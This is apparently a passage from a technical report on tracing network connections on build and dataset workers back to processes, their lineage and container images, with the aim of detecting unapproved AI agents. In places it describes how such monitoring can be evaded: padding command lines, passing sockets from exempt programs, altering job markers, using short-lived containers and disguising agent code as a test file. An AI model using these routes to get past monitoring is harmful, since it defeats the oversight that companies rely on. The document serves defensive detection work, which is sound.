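*Process level network security monitoring & enforcement with eBPF* (Fournier, 2020) shows how misleading the current process can be at the level of packets. It describes a prototype that Fournier built at Datadog, a monitoring software company, to allow or drop individual packets according to the process behind them.

Fournier first considered reading the current process in the kernel function that sends packets. In his test, a process in one container sent data to a process in another container on the same machine, and the second container returned an acknowledgement. The sensor attributed both packets to process 16679 in the first container, although the acknowledgement came from the second. The shared kernel evidently handled the incoming data and sent the acknowledgement while process 16679 was still running.

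He then tried socket cookies, which are numbers that the kernel assigns to sockets and that stay the same for a socket's life. A sensor could save the process for each cookie and look it up when a packet passes. This failed too. The hook was on the host's end of the virtual link between host and container, where many packets are not yet linked to a socket, so the helper function that should have returned the cookie almost always returned 0.

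Fournier eventually solved this by recording flows in advance. The kernel runs a security check on each outgoing flow after it has chosen the source port and while the calling process is still running. The prototype stored the address, port and process at this check, then used the stored entry to attribute later packets in both directions. Fournier measured an added delay of about 200 microseconds for a normal packet and about 400 for the slowest kind, DNS packets that also triggered an alert. The delay seems acceptable for most jobs, though he measured it on one small machine and did not consider the prototype ready for production. He also mentioned the control-group hook for socket creation as an option he had not yet explored.

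### Storing the owner with the socket

Fournier's solution works for a general reason: it identifies the process at a reliable moment and only looks it up afterwards. A sensor that needs connection records rather than packet filtering can do the same with less code. In outline, for outgoing TCP connections:

```
when a process creates socket s:
    creator[s] = identify(current process)

when a process calls connect on s:
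    caller[s] = identify(current process)
    log("attempt", destination, creator[s], caller[s])

when s changes from "first packet sent" to "established":
    # the current process may be unrelated, so do not read it
    log("opened", addresses and ports of s,
        creator[s] or "unknown", caller[s] or "unknown")

when the kernel destroys s:
    delete creator[s] and caller[s]
```

The function `identify` should return the process ID, the program's name, its control group and a stable key for the process. It should collect these inside the kernel because the process may be gone a few milliseconds later. Convis collects only the process ID at the hook and looks up the rest in /proc, so if a process is very short-lived, the lookup could come too late to find the program's name.

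The code logs connection attempts as well as opened connections because a refused connection is never established. An agent scanning an internal network for open services would cause many refused connections, which may be the clearest sign of what it is doing.

A simple sensor might key its table by the socket's memory address. As Gregg points out, the kernel reuses that address once the connection has ended, so an old entry would give a new connection the wrong owner. Deleting the entry as soon as the process closes the socket would be too early, because the kernel still has closing packets to exchange. Where the kernel version supports it, eBPF storage attached to the socket itself is safer, because the kernel removes it together with the socket.

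### UDP, accepted connections and shared sockets

UDP, the other common transport protocol, has no opening exchange, so there is no moment when a connection is established. It still matters for finding agents because most DNS queries use it, as does HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol. A process can call `connect` once to fix a UDP socket's destination, or it can give an address with every message. eBPF Docs lists control-group hooks for both connecting and sending. A sensor needs both because the sending hook does not run for messages on a socket with a fixed destination. The sensor then has to group messages that share the same five values, and end the group after a period of silence, to produce something comparable to the firewall's record.

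A worker accepts connections when it acts as a server. Test jobs often start a small web server and connect to it, and some agents offer their tools through a local server. The server process first opens a listening socket. When a client connects, the kernel completes the handshake and creates a new socket before any process has called `accept`, so there is no correct process to record yet. The process that then calls `accept` is the owner. Glozer's code for this case runs when the kernel's accept function returns, and reads the process ID together with both addresses and ports.

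Several processes can also share a socket. A child process receives copies of its parent's file descriptors, so if a Python program opens a connection and then forks several children, the socket is open in all of them. A polling sensor would find several owners, whereas the code above would record only the parent. A process can also pass an open socket to an unrelated process through a local communication channel. Node.js does this to distribute connections among its own processes. An attacker could use a program exempt from the detection rules to open a connection and pass it to an agent.

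For these cases, the most useful owner is the process that sends the data. A sensor can compare the current process at each send with the stored caller and log an event only if they differ. Gregg warns that sends and receives are so frequent that even a small overhead per call adds up. On a worker, it may be reasonable to enable this check only for connections to model APIs and internal services.

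The sensor has no stored owner for connections that opened before it started. On a persistent worker, these may include the runner software's own connection to the service that assigns jobs. The sensor can look up owners for these connections by scanning /proc once at startup. It should attach its hooks before the scan, or it will miss any connection that opens between the two steps. The scan shows which processes hold a socket at that time but not which one created it, so the log should mark these owners as less certain. On an ephemeral worker, starting the sensor before the runner software avoids most of the problem.

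### Why a process number is not enough

A process number that was correct when recorded can later refer to a different process, because the kernel reuses numbers. Linux assigns them in increasing order and returns to the low numbers when it reaches a limit. The traditional limit is 32,768, although many current systems raise it to 4,194,304. On a worker that starts 50 processes a second, the numbers would start to repeat after about 11 minutes with the lower limit and about 23 hours with the higher one. Threads use numbers from the same range, which shortens both times.

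Suppose an analyst searches a month of logs from build-07 for process 48213. The results could include the Python process, a compiler from the week before and a shell from another project's job. Joining the connection log to the process log by process number alone would match some connections to several possible processes and others to a single wrong one.

Four values together make a reliable key:

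- the host, identified by something that differs between workers created from the same image, such as the number that the cloud provider assigns to each virtual machine;
- the boot, for which Linux generates a random identifier each time it starts;
- the process number on the host, rather than the number inside the container, which several containers can use at the same time;
- the time at which the process started.

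The boot identifier is necessary because Linux measures a process's start time from the last boot. A service that starts automatically may therefore get the same process ID and almost the same start time after every restart.

According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_stat(5)*, the start time is field 22 of /proc/PID/stat, in clock ticks. There are usually 100 ticks in a second. Navin P, in *pid start time and new display field in proc pid stat*, a kernel change proposed in 2021, objects that the value is not unique because the kernel rounds it down from a more precise time. The combination of start time and process number is nearly always unique, though, since the kernel would have to use up all its process numbers within a hundredth of a second to repeat both. Rounding causes a more practical problem when a company combines sources. An eBPF sensor can record the start time in nanoseconds,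 so the company has to divide that value by 10 million and discard the remainder before comparing it with one from /proc.

Existing products use similar keys. Elastic's *Process fields* describes a globally unique process identifier as common practice to guard against the reuse of process numbers, and suggests hashing several identifying values as one way to build it. Tetragon, an open-source eBPF sensor for Kubernetes, attaches an identifier named `exec_id` to its events. Tetragon's *Process execution* defines it as the value that correlates all the recorded activity of a process. A sample `exec_id` from Tetragon decodes to text containing the machine's name, the time value 13548674321373 and process number 52699. It has no boot identifier, but if the time value is in nanoseconds, a collision after a restart is very unlikely.

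The key identifies a process rather than a program. A process keeps its number and start time when it replaces its program with another, as shells sometimes do when they run their last command. A connection record therefore also needs the name of the program that was running when the connection opened.

### Datadog's replacement of polling

Datadog's product for monitoring network connections shows how much these choices matter in production. The eBPF Foundation's case study of the product relies on Datadog's own account. Datadog sells the product and the foundation exists to promote eBPF, so neither had much reason to dwell on failures. The case study also does not give the share of connections that lacked an owner before or after the change.

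Datadog already used eBPF to find the process number for each connection, but its sensor polled the container software at intervals to find out which container the process belonged to. A process that started and ended between two polls was often missing from the results, so Datadog had the correct process number but could not name the container. The company replaced this polling with a stream of events from eBPF programs, which includes the container for each process and covers short-lived ones.

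This is credible because it follows from how polling works, and more so because Datadog reported a drawback. The event stream increased processor use, though Datadog decided the gain in accuracy was worth it. The case study also reports a reduction in processor use of about 35%, but that came from a separate change to how the sensor tracks translated network addresses. A company that switches from polling to process events should expect higher processor use, especially on build workers.

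The case study also suggests that replacing one polling step may not help much if another remains. An agent that runs a series of short commands creates the kind of process that Datadog's earlier method missed.

### Windows and macOS

Some workers run Windows or macOS, for example to build desktop programs or iPhone apps. On Windows, the usual free tool is Sysmon, which according to Microsoft can optionally log network connections with their source process. Perez reports in *Building a Detection Foundation* that Microsoft planned to include Sysmon in Windows 11 and Windows Server. EventSentry's *Event ID 3* lists both a process number and a process GUID among the fields of Sysmon's network event. Sysmon creates the GUID as an identifier because Windows reuses process numbers.

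Sysmon also has trouble with short-lived processes. In the forum thread *Process information missing from network connection events*, a user reported in 2022 that running curl on Windows 11 with Sysmon 13.34 consistently produced a network event with an all-zero GUID. A company should repeat this test on its own version.

On macOS, a company can use a content filter, a program built with Apple's Network Extension framework that receives information about each new connection. This includes two audit tokens, which are operating system values that each identify a process. One token is for the source app and the other is for the source process, and they can differ when a system process opens a connection for an app. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, explains that Network Extension has no direct way to find the "responsible" process, such as the terminal app from which someone started a command.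 Developers often combine Network Extension with Endpoint Security, a separate Apple framework that reports the responsible process.

| | Windows: Sysmon network event | macOS: Network Extension content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Process information | Process number, program path, user | Audit tokens for the source app and the source process |
| Protection against number reuse | Process GUID | Audit token, which includes a version number as well as the process number |
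| Connection details | Protocol, both addresses and both ports | Protocol and the local and remote endpoints |
| What the company must do | Enable the event, which is off by default | Install and approve a filter |
| Known weakness | Reports of missing process information for short-lived programs | No direct link to the responsible process |

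## Process lineage and command lines

The sensor on build-07 has identified process 48213, a Python program, as the owner of the connection to the model API. Tests, approved agents and malicious packages can all run in Python, so the analyst still needs to know what started the process. Its process lineage, the chain of parent processes back to the one that started the job, usually shows this.

### Recording processes as they start

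Linux usually starts a program in two stages. A process first creates a near-copy of itself, which has a new process number but runs the same program. The copy then replaces that program with another. For example, when a shell starts Python, the kernel creates a second shell process, which then becomes Python. An exit event marks the end of the process.

A sensor that recorded only executions would have no entry for a process that never executes a new program, such as the copies that some Python servers create to handle several requests at once. A sensor that recorded only creations would list process 48213 as a shell. The sensor also needs a list of programs for each process, because a script whose first line is `#!/usr/bin/env python3` runs the small program `env` first and then Python. In outline, the sensor has to do the following:

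```
when process P creates process C:
    parent[C] = P
    job[C] = job[P]
    programs[C] = [latest program of P]

when process P executes a program:
    add (time, path, hash, arguments, script, working directory)
        to programs[P]

when process P exits:
    ended[P] = time
    # keep the entry, because P may have living descendants
```

P and C stand for the stable process keys, not bare process numbers. To get the lineage, the analyst follows the `parent` entries from the connection's owner back to the runner software.

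The sensor has to store these entries as the events arrive because the kernel changes its record of a process's parent if the parent exits first. The kernel assigns the child to the nearest living ancestor that has registered to adopt orphans. If there is none, the child goes to process 1, the first process on the machine or in the container. For example, if an installation script starts Python in the background and exits a few milliseconds later, a list of running processes will then show Python under process 1, where many ordinary system services also appear, while the stored entry still lists the installation script as the parent.

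This reassignment, known as reparenting, also happens in normal operation. Jenkins, a widely used open-source build system, detaches the scripts of its Pipeline shell steps on Linux so that they can keep running if the worker loses contact with the main server. The live process tree therefore does not connect these scripts to Jenkins.

Windows does not assign a process a new parent when the original exits, but it keeps only the parent's process ID, which may later be reused for another process. A Windows program can also name a different process as the parent of one it creates. A sensor should therefore record both the process that requested the creation and the parent that Windows reports.

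### Two lineages for one connection

Two invented histories of build-07 could both lead to the connection at 02:14:07. Runner.Listener and Runner.Worker are the two main programs of GitHub's runner software. The first waits for jobs and starts the second for each one. In the first history, the project's declared test step calls the model:

```
Runner.Listener
└─ Runner.Worker
   └─ bash -e /opt/runner/_work/_temp/7c1e.sh     step "Run tests"
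      └─ python3 -m pytest tests/test_summary.py
```

In the second, a package's installation script starts Python in the background:

```
Runner.Listener
└─ Runner.Worker
   └─ bash -e /opt/runner/_work/_temp/b20a.sh     step "Install packages"
      └─ npm install
         └─ sh -c "node setup.js"                 exits at 02:13:58
            └─ node setup.js                      exits at 02:13:58
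               └─ python3 sync.py
```

Both lineages end in the same Python program and the same destination. The fields that the sensor stores differ as follows.

| Field | Test step | Installation script | What the field adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable path and hash | /usr/bin/python3.12, unmodified | The same | Rules out another program that calls itself python3 |
| Command line | Names a test file | Names `sync.py` | Suggests the purpose of the first process, but not of the second |
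| Working directory | The project's folder | The folder of one npm package | Shows which `sync.py` ran and which package supplied it |
| Script hash | Matches the test file in the repository | Matches nothing in the repository | Identifies the code that Python ran |
| Parent | The step's shell | `node setup.js` | Shows that a package's own script started Python |
| Earlier ancestors | Runner software | `npm install`, the step's shell, runner software | Links Python to the installation |
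| Parent's exit | After Python's exit | 9 seconds before the connection | Shows that Python continued after the installation script finished |

The second lineage gives the analyst a good reason to look at the package, because very few packages need a background process that contacts a model API. It does not prove that an agent is running, since some packages download additional files during installation and a few start helper programs.

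The same entries show whether Python started shell commands after the model's replies, as an agent would. For an approved agent, the lineage can connect an upload by `curl` to the agent several levels above it, and the agent's tool log may show why it ran the command. Elastic has a detection rule that uses this lineage to group alerts from AI tools and all their descendant processes.

An intruder who can edit the repository could put the agent's code in `tests/test_summary.py`. The agent would then have the same lineage as the real test, and the script's hash would probably be the only field in the table that differed.

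### Finding the job when the lineage breaks

When a service outside the job starts a process, the process's lineage leads to that service. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency-mining attack that affected more than 2,000 cloud hosts. The attacker got in through a database with a weak password, then added the malware to the machine's schedule of recurring commands. From then on, the malware's lineage led to the scheduler instead of the database.

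A control group can sometimes link a process to its job after the parent process exits, because a new process starts in its parent's control group and stays there. This works only if each job has its own group. When a GitHub runner runs as an ordinary system service on a persistent worker, all its jobs normally share the service's group, which identifies the runner but not the job. A company can solve this by starting each job in a separate group, although a process with administrator rights can still move itself to another group.

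Linux also gives each process a session identifier, originally to group everything that someone started from one terminal. Children inherit it and keep it after their parent exits. But programs that move to the background usually start a new session, and Node.js starts one whenever a script asks for a detached child. The identifier is therefore least reliable for processes like `python3 sync.py`.

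Build systems also put job markers in environment variables, which child processes normally inherit. GitHub Actions and Jenkins both provide them.

| | GitHub Actions | Jenkins |
|---|---|---|
| Run | `GITHUB_RUN_ID` and `GITHUB_RUN_ATTEMPT` | `JOB_NAME` and `BUILD_NUMBER` |
| Part of the run | `GITHUB_JOB` | `STAGE_NAME` in Pipeline jobs |
| Step | `GITHUB_ACTION` | No standard variable |
| Marker for cleaning up leftover processes | `RUNNER_TRACKING_ID` | `JENKINS_NODE_COOKIE` in Pipeline jobs |

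The GitHub run number stays the same when someone reruns a workflow, so the sensor also needs the attempt number. `GITHUB_JOB` is the job's identifier in the workflow file. If the workflow repeats a job with different settings, for example to test several versions of Python, all the copies have the same `GITHUB_JOB` value. `RUNNER_TRACKING_ID` distinguishes them because the runner gives each job a random value. At the end of a job, the runner terminates any processes that still have this value.

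Jenkins cleans up in a similar way. Its documentation has instructions for changing the marker so that a process survives, and an intruder can make the same change. The `sudo` command, which runs a program with another user's rights, also removes most environment variables by default.

The sensor should therefore read the markers once, from the step's first shell, and pass them to all descendants through the stored lineage, as the line `job[C] = job[P]` does in the outline. If a process's own marker is later missing or different, the sensor can record the disagreement without losing the process's link to its job. It should copy only the variables it needs, since the rest of the environment often contains secrets.

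Matching by time is a weaker alternative. StepSecurity collects the start and end times of each step and links every event to the step that produced it. A sensor that used the times alone could easily choose the wrong step on build-07. If the installation step ended at 02:14:01 and the test step began a second later, the connection at 02:14:07 would appear to belong to the tests, even though the installation script had started the process. Using the process's start time instead would give the right step.

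StepSecurity's *Workflow Runs* describes how paid-tier customers can open a network event, see the process ID and arguments, and move up the process tree. A separate column marks connections from GitHub's own runner infrastructure, so the analyst can set them aside before looking at the job's own traffic.

### What a command line can hide

A command line is often the quickest way to understand a process, but the recorded version may be incomplete. Linux allows a single argument of up to 128 kibibytes, and many sensors store much less. An intruder can add padding so that the sensor cuts off the revealing part. The sensor should therefore store the shortened text along with the original length and a hash of the full line.

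Programs can also change their displayed command line after they start. npm does this harmlessly to show a tidier title. Recording the arguments at execution captures the original command line, whereas reading them from /proc later may return the changed one.

Command lines can also contain passwords and tokens. Recording a command such as `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer …"` would copy a working token into the process log and every system that receives the log. GitHub hides known secrets in its job logs, but this does not protect a separate sensor's records. The sensor should remove secrets on the worker before it sends anything. It can replace each one with a keyed hash, a short code computed with a secret key, so analysts can tell when two commands used the same token without seeing the token.

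Removing too much from command lines can also delete evidence of an attack. In the mining attack, the attacker encoded commands in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Nodlink, one of the five detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested, found 86% of the malicious processes because such command lines were unusual. A filter that deleted every long, random-looking string would have deleted this evidence.

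The largest gap concerns interpreters. The program the kernel executes is only Python, Node.js or a shell, and the code it interprets can be in several places.

| Command line | Where the code is | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|
| `python3 sync.py` | A file in the working directory | Full path and hash of the file |
| `python3 -c "…"` | The command line itself | Hash and length of the full line |
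| `bash`, reading from a pipe | Output of another process | The process that wrote to the pipe |
| `python3 -m pytest tests/` | The test tool and the files it loads | Version of the repository and any changed test files |
| `bash -e /opt/runner/_work/_temp/7c1e.sh` | A temporary file that the runner later deletes | Hash or protected copy of the script |

At a minimum, a company should record the executable's full path and hash, the script file and its hash, and the working directory. A program's name is not enough, as the miner shows. The attacker changed the list of folders the system searches for programs, so that the malware ran as `postmaster`, a legitimate database command. The full path or the hash would have revealed the difference. Hashing every file at every start would slow down a busy worker, but the sensor can reuse a stored hash until the file changes.

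*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis et al., 2026) provides some evidence that executable paths are valuable. The study compared selected trained detectors with a simple list of the executable names and paths seen during training. Across four public datasets, the list matched or beat those detectors on key measures of alert performance. On a build worker, the list would need an exception for newly compiled programs.

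None of these fields reveals code that an intruder loads into an existing process without starting a program or opening a script file. The lineage and command line would both still look normal.

### Does lineage improve alert triage?

Researchers have tested lineage mainly as part of provenance, a wider record of how processes, files and connections affect one another. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) begins with a problem much like the one on build-07. Two processes each make an unusual connection to another machine in the company. One is malware that an employee downloaded through a browser, and the other is PowerShell running the support team's diagnostic script. An analyst can tell the two alerts apart only by seeing what happened before and after each connection.

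Their system, NoDoze, takes alerts from an existing detector and scores the chains of events around them. For each event e, such as a program connecting to an address, it calculates

M(e) = (times this source did this to this destination) / (times this source did this to any destination)

It identifies a process by its path, arguments and user group, and leaves out the process number so that it can compare different runs. It then multiplies the values along the chain:

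anomaly score = 1 − ∏ [IN(source) × M(e) × OUT(destination) × α]

IN and OUT are weights between 0 and 1. For a process, they measure how rarely it receives or sends information in a new way. The factor α corrects for the length of the chain. If a test contacted the model API in 300 of its 400 recorded connections, M would be 0.75. If `sync.py` had never contacted the API before, M would be 0 and the whole chain would get the maximum anomaly score of 1.

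The formula is sensible for office computers but poorly suited to build workers. Any event that is new for its source makes the product zero, so a routine update can score as high as an attack. Comparing each chain only with others from the same kind of job would help, unless the job has just changed.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers over five days. The existing detector raised 364 alerts, 50 of them from attacks the researchers had simulated. With the threshold set to keep all 50, NoDoze removed 84% of the 314 false alarms, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. The share of alerts that were real rose from 14% to about 50%. The same ratio would raise the probability of an agent run only from 0.2% to 1.2% in the earlier example, where the odds were much lower, at 2 agent runs to 1,000 legitimate ones.

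The test was also favourable to NoDoze because the researchers chose the threshold using the same alerts and assumed that the existing detector had missed no attacks. NoDoze also used events that followed the alert, so the improvement did not come from parent processes alone.

Much of the benefit may be available with fewer resources. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) groups alerts mainly by the command line of the process that caused them, and also checks features such as the program's path, signature and user. For command lines that fit no group, it also uses how often the parent and child programs appear together. It removed 82.5% and 84% of the false alerts in two sets of customer alerts. It kept every malicious alert in the first set but lost 5.7% of them in the second, which seems a serious loss for a security team.

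Oliver and colleagues also compared their method, Carbon Filter, with NoDoze on 491 public alerts. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Carbon Filter reached 0.94 and NoDoze 0.60, far below the 0.95 that Hassan and colleagues had measured for NoDoze on their own data. NoDoze took about 10 seconds per alert and Carbon Filter 0.002 seconds. The researchers had to adapt NoDoze for the comparison, and several of them work at Broadcom, which uses Carbon Filter in its security products. Even so, the result suggests that a company should start with good command-line records before it invests in scoring whole chains.

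More recent tests are less encouraging for automatic scoring. Xiao and colleagues ran five provenance detectors on data from users of two commercial security services. Their average AUC was only 0.61 for the mining attack and 0.57 for a long-running theft of information. Nodlink did much better, at 0.92 and 0.94, which the researchers attribute to its use of details such as command lines. On a computer whose activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items, and a build worker would probably cause similar false alarms.

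Xiao and colleagues cut Nodlink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping processes with similar activity and treating frequent ones as false alarms. Analysts could also check one process per group, which reduced their work by two-thirds. In the mining attack, the 27,329 malicious processes that Nodlink flagged in one run came from 112 distinct programs or files. Analysts are therefore better served by a list that combines repeated runs of the same program, although the sensor still needs a separate entry for every process.

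Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, tested whether a model can learn to use the events that led to an alert. They used two public datasets, with seven attack alerts in one test and four in the other. Ranking alerts by how unusual the surrounding events were put at most two of the seven in the top five, and none of the four. A model trained on known attacks put three of the seven and three of the four there. Since both methods had the same events, the study shows that rarity is a poor way to rank alerts, but it does not measure what the events contribute. Eleven alerts are also too few for a firm conclusion.

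In the second dataset, including events from the 40 minutes after each alert improved the average position of the attack alerts from 22nd to between 8th and 9th, but only two of the four stayed in the top five. Longer waits did not consistently help. An agent can do a lot of damage in 40 minutes, so a company would probably want to rank alerts immediately and again later.

None of these studies measured how much lineage improves detection of agents on automation workers. Until someone does, specific rules are a safer use of lineage than a general rarity score. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Elastic recommended watching for programs that process untrusted data, such as the queue runner Celery, when they unexpectedly start a shell or a download tool. This rule suits dataset workers, where few jobs need to start either one. On a build worker, where shells start constantly, the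 rule has to include more of the lineage. For example, it could match a Python process that descends from an npm installation script and contacts a model API.

Elastic also suggests using lineage to reduce alerts from routine work such as repeated package installations. It advises against trusting everything below an approved agent or worker process, and recommends still alerting on credential access and unusual destinations there. An approved agent that exceeds its task still has the lineage the company expects.

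## Containers and image digests

The lineage of the Python process on build-07 shows how it was started, but not whether jobs of that kind normally contact a model API. To find out, the analyst has to compare the job with earlier ones. If the job runs in a container, its image is a good basis for the comparison, because containers created from the same image start with the same files.

### From a process to its image

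Suppose build-07 belongs to a Kubernetes cluster and runs each job in a pod. The kernel can identify the process that opened the connection, but the image has to be identified through the container runtime, the software that creates containers and stores images. A chain of identifiers links the process to the image.

| Value | Example on build-07 | Component that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | `…pod6c1f….slice/cri-containerd-4f9c21ab77e0….scope` | The kernel, using a name that Kubernetes and the runtime chose |
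| Container identifier | `4f9c21ab77e0…` | The sensor, which extracts it from the group's name |
| Runtime record | Image, mounted folders, start time | The runtime, such as containerd or Docker |
| Pod | `job-8841` in the namespace `builds` | The runtime or the Kubernetes API |
| Image digest | `sha256:7a41…` | The runtime's image store |

A sensor can read the control group in the kernel while the process is opening its connection, but it has to get the image from the runtime. Falco, an open-source sensor that checks kernel events against rules, works this way. According to Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs*, the container identifier is reliably available because it comes from the control group, and Falco uses it to request the other details from the runtime. If the runtime responds slowly, the image, digest and pod name may still be missing when Falco reports an event.

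If a container ends before the runtime returns its details, the connection record can permanently lack an image and pod and have only a container identifier. This may happen with a container that exists for 300 milliseconds. Docker also has an option that deletes a container's record as soon as it exits.

To avoid this, the sensor should request the runtime record when the container starts, rather than at its first connection, and keep a copy after the container ends. Podtrace (2026), an open-source tracing tool for Kubernetes, also keeps a short-lived table of process names and control groups captured in the kernel, which it uses for network events whose hooks cannot supply the process name.

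In an event format that Google publishes for its container operating system, each process event has a container number, and a separate message links that number to the pod and image. An analyst can join the two later, as long as the second message arrived. Like a process number, the container number is unique only within one machine.

Detection rules should treat a missing digest as a finding. A rule that flags new destinations for each known digest would skip any connection without one, and an intruder could exploit this by running each command in a separate, very short-lived container.

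Build jobs that create their own containers cause further gaps. If a job runs a Docker daemon inside its container, the host's runtime records only the outer container, and the records of the inner ones disappear with the job. When a job builds an image, an instruction such as `RUN npm install` runs in a temporary container before the new image is complete, so the image has no digest yet. The best substitute is the digest of the base image together with a hash of the build file.

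Kubernetes normally gives each pod its own address, so a company could also identify pods by address, except those that share the host's network. These pods' connections all leave from build-07's address. A pod's containers also share one address, so it cannot distinguish a job from a helper container in the same pod. The chain from process to control group works in both cases because it does not use the address. Falco has a field that marks containers on the host's network, so analysts can tell when a match by address is unreliable.

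### Four identifiers for the same image

People usually refer to an image by its tag, such as `node-test:22`. A tag is a label in a registry, the server that stores images, and anyone with the right permissions can move it to different content. Tags in code repositories can also be moved, and attackers did this in March 2025. An intrusion in July 2026 involved an image substituted under a trusted name.

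A digest is safer because it is a hash of the content, so a change to a single byte gives a different digest. However, an image consists of several documents, and each has its own digest:

```
tag  registry.example/node-test:22
└─ index                   sha256:7a41…
   ├─ manifest for amd64   sha256:c3e8…
   │  ├─ configuration     sha256:0f96…
   │  └─ compressed layers sha256:b2d0…, sha256:94ac…
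   └─ manifest for arm64   sha256:51bd…
      └─ …
```

The index lists one manifest for each platform, such as Linux on Intel-compatible (amd64) or ARM processors. Each manifest lists a configuration and the layers, which are compressed archives of files. The configuration contains a hash of each uncompressed layer and settings such as the start command.

When build-07 starts a container from `node-test:22`, its runtime reads the index, selects the manifest for its own processor and downloads the configuration and layers. If the runtime is containerd, the records could look like this:

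| Where the analyst looks | Value | Kind of digest |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, entry for the tag | `sha256:7a41…` | Index |
| Registry, entry for amd64 | `sha256:c3e8…` | Platform manifest |
| Kubernetes pod status | `registry.example/node-test@sha256:7a41…` | Index |
| Runtime's list of local images | `0f96…` | Configuration |

All four entries describe the same image. An analyst who compared the runtime's `0f96…` with the registry's `7a41…` could wrongly conclude that somebody had replaced the image.

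The meaning of "image ID" also depends on the software. Docker traditionally used the configuration digest, but its newer image store uses the digest of the index or manifest. Elastic's log format allows for this by storing a list of digests for each image. Each entry holds only the hash algorithm and value, so a company still has to record which kind of digest it is. In Google Cloud's *google.cloud.securitycenter v1.types.Container*, the image ID is optional because some runtimes do not supply one. An image that a job built locally and never uploaded may have no registry digest.

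The configuration digest is probably the best of the three for comparing behaviour, because it depends on the uncompressed files and the settings. The index digest changes when the publisher adds another platform, even if the files for amd64 stay the same, and the manifest digest changes if someone compresses the same layers differently. However, the configuration normally includes a creation time, so rebuilding identical files usually produces a new configuration digest. The company should also store the other two digests so that it can match its records to the registry's.

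### What Falco and Tetragon record

Falco and Tetragon can both link a connection to a container image, but they use similar field names for different values. In Tetragon's sample event, `image.id` is a repository name followed by a SHA-256 digest, and it corresponds to Falco's `container.image.digest`. Falco's `container.image.id` is a separate, shorter value, so joining the two tools' logs on "image ID" would match almost nothing.

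| | Falco | Tetragon |
|---|---|---|
| Container identifier | First 12 characters from the kernel, full identifier after the lookup | Full identifier, preceded by the runtime's name |
| Registry digest | `container.image.digest` | `image.id` |
| Pod | Name, namespace, unique identifier and labels, from the runtime | Name and namespace, among other fields |
| Process | Number, start time and ancestors | `exec_id` and `parent_exec_id` |
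| Connection | Both addresses, both ports and the protocol | The same |

Alibaba Cloud's *Fields in Tetragon runtime logs* lists the connection's addresses and ports alongside the two process identifiers. An analyst can therefore trace a connection to the program's start event, and from there to the pod and image.

Singh and Colvin say in *Advanced Network Traffic Analysis with Splunk and Isovalent* that Tetragon ties each network flow, including failed connection attempts, to a program, its arguments and the hash of its container image. Their article promotes a product that uses Tetragon, and it does not report how often the image hash is missing, so a company would need to measure this itself, particularly for its shortest jobs.

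### The digest as a key for expected behaviour

Containers with the same files and the same job should make similar connections. If containers running an image for converting datasets have contacted the same six services for a month, a connection to a seventh needs an explanation. If the digest has not changed, an update to the image cannot be the reason.

The digest should be only part of the key, because the same image can behave differently with different settings. *BEACON* (2025), a study of automatic security policies for containers, compares the system calls of official Docker images with and without various Docker options. On a worker, the key should include at least the digest, the job type and the main settings the container started with.

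The company can estimate how surprising a new destination is with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for predicting how often something unseen will appear:

expected number of new destinations in the next run ≈ Q₁ / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, and Q₁ is the number of destinations that appeared in exactly one of them. Suppose the company has recorded 500 legitimate runs of the dataset image, and two destinations appeared in only one run each. The estimate is 2/500, so the chance that the next legitimate run contacts a new destination is at most about 0.4%. If 60% of runs with an unapproved agent would contact a new destination, the likelihood ratio is at least 150, compared with 90 in the earlier example.

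A general-purpose build image gives a much weaker result. It contains compilers and package managers but runs whatever code each project supplies, so its connections depend mostly on the project. If 90 destinations each appeared in only one of 500 runs, the chance of a new destination in the next run could be as high as 18%, and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 3.3. Keeping a separate history for each project and job should help, though each history would contain fewer runs.

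The estimate assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. It works better with domain names than with IP addresses, because a service that often changes its address would look like many rare destinations. The greatest practical difficulty is that each rebuilt image gets a new digest with no history, which would happen every week at a company that rebuilds its images weekly. The company could carry over the previous image's list of destinations and check any additions by hand until the new image has enough history.

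### Learning from identical containers

*FRAPpuccino* (2017) describes a system that turns the activity of each running copy of a program into a set of numbers, groups similar copies and reports any that deviate. It assumes that most copies are legitimate. That assumption fails if they all start from the same malicious image, because the malicious behaviour would then be normal.

*Towards Scalable Cluster Auditing through Grammatical Inference over Provenance Graphs* (Hassan, Lemay and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar idea to containers. Its system, Winnower, used the Linux audit log and a security label on each container to find the container's ID and image ID. It removed details that differ between copies of a container, such as process numbers and times, but kept program names, working directories and command lines. It then merged the records of all the copies into one model that showed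 how many copies had behaved in each way.

One test of Winnower resembles an attack on a dataset worker. Ten containers processed user-uploaded pictures, and a malicious picture made one of them open a shell connected to the attacker. The original audit records formed a graph with 64,811 nodes, but in Winnower's merged model an administrator could find the shell easily because it appeared in only one container. Winnower also reduced the log from 231 MB to 0.3 MB.

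The log reduction was smaller for build workers. Hassan and colleagues ran ten containers from the same image, each building a different Java project, and attacked one of them. The log shrank by about 94%, from 301 MB to 19 MB, compared with more than 99.5% in the other four tests. Hassan and colleagues explain that each project would need its own model. They also showed how an administrator could detect this attack with a hand-written rule that looked for shells with administrator rights. That rule could cause constant alerts on build workers whose containers run with those rights by default.

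Winnower's handling of addresses would also make agents harder to detect. When a process had more connections than a set limit, Winnower replaced their addresses with the smallest network range that contained them all. If the addresses included 10.20.4.17 and 203.0.113.40, that range would be the whole IPv4 internet, because the two addresses differ in their first bit. Any new IPv4 destination would then fit the model.

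Later systems often learn from system calls instead. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes one that examines 30 system calls at a time and separates malicious from normal container activity with an F1 score of 99.8%. Counts of system calls may not help much with an agent, though, because uploading a file to the company's storage requires almost the same calls as uploading it to a stranger's server.

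### Following a process across the container boundary

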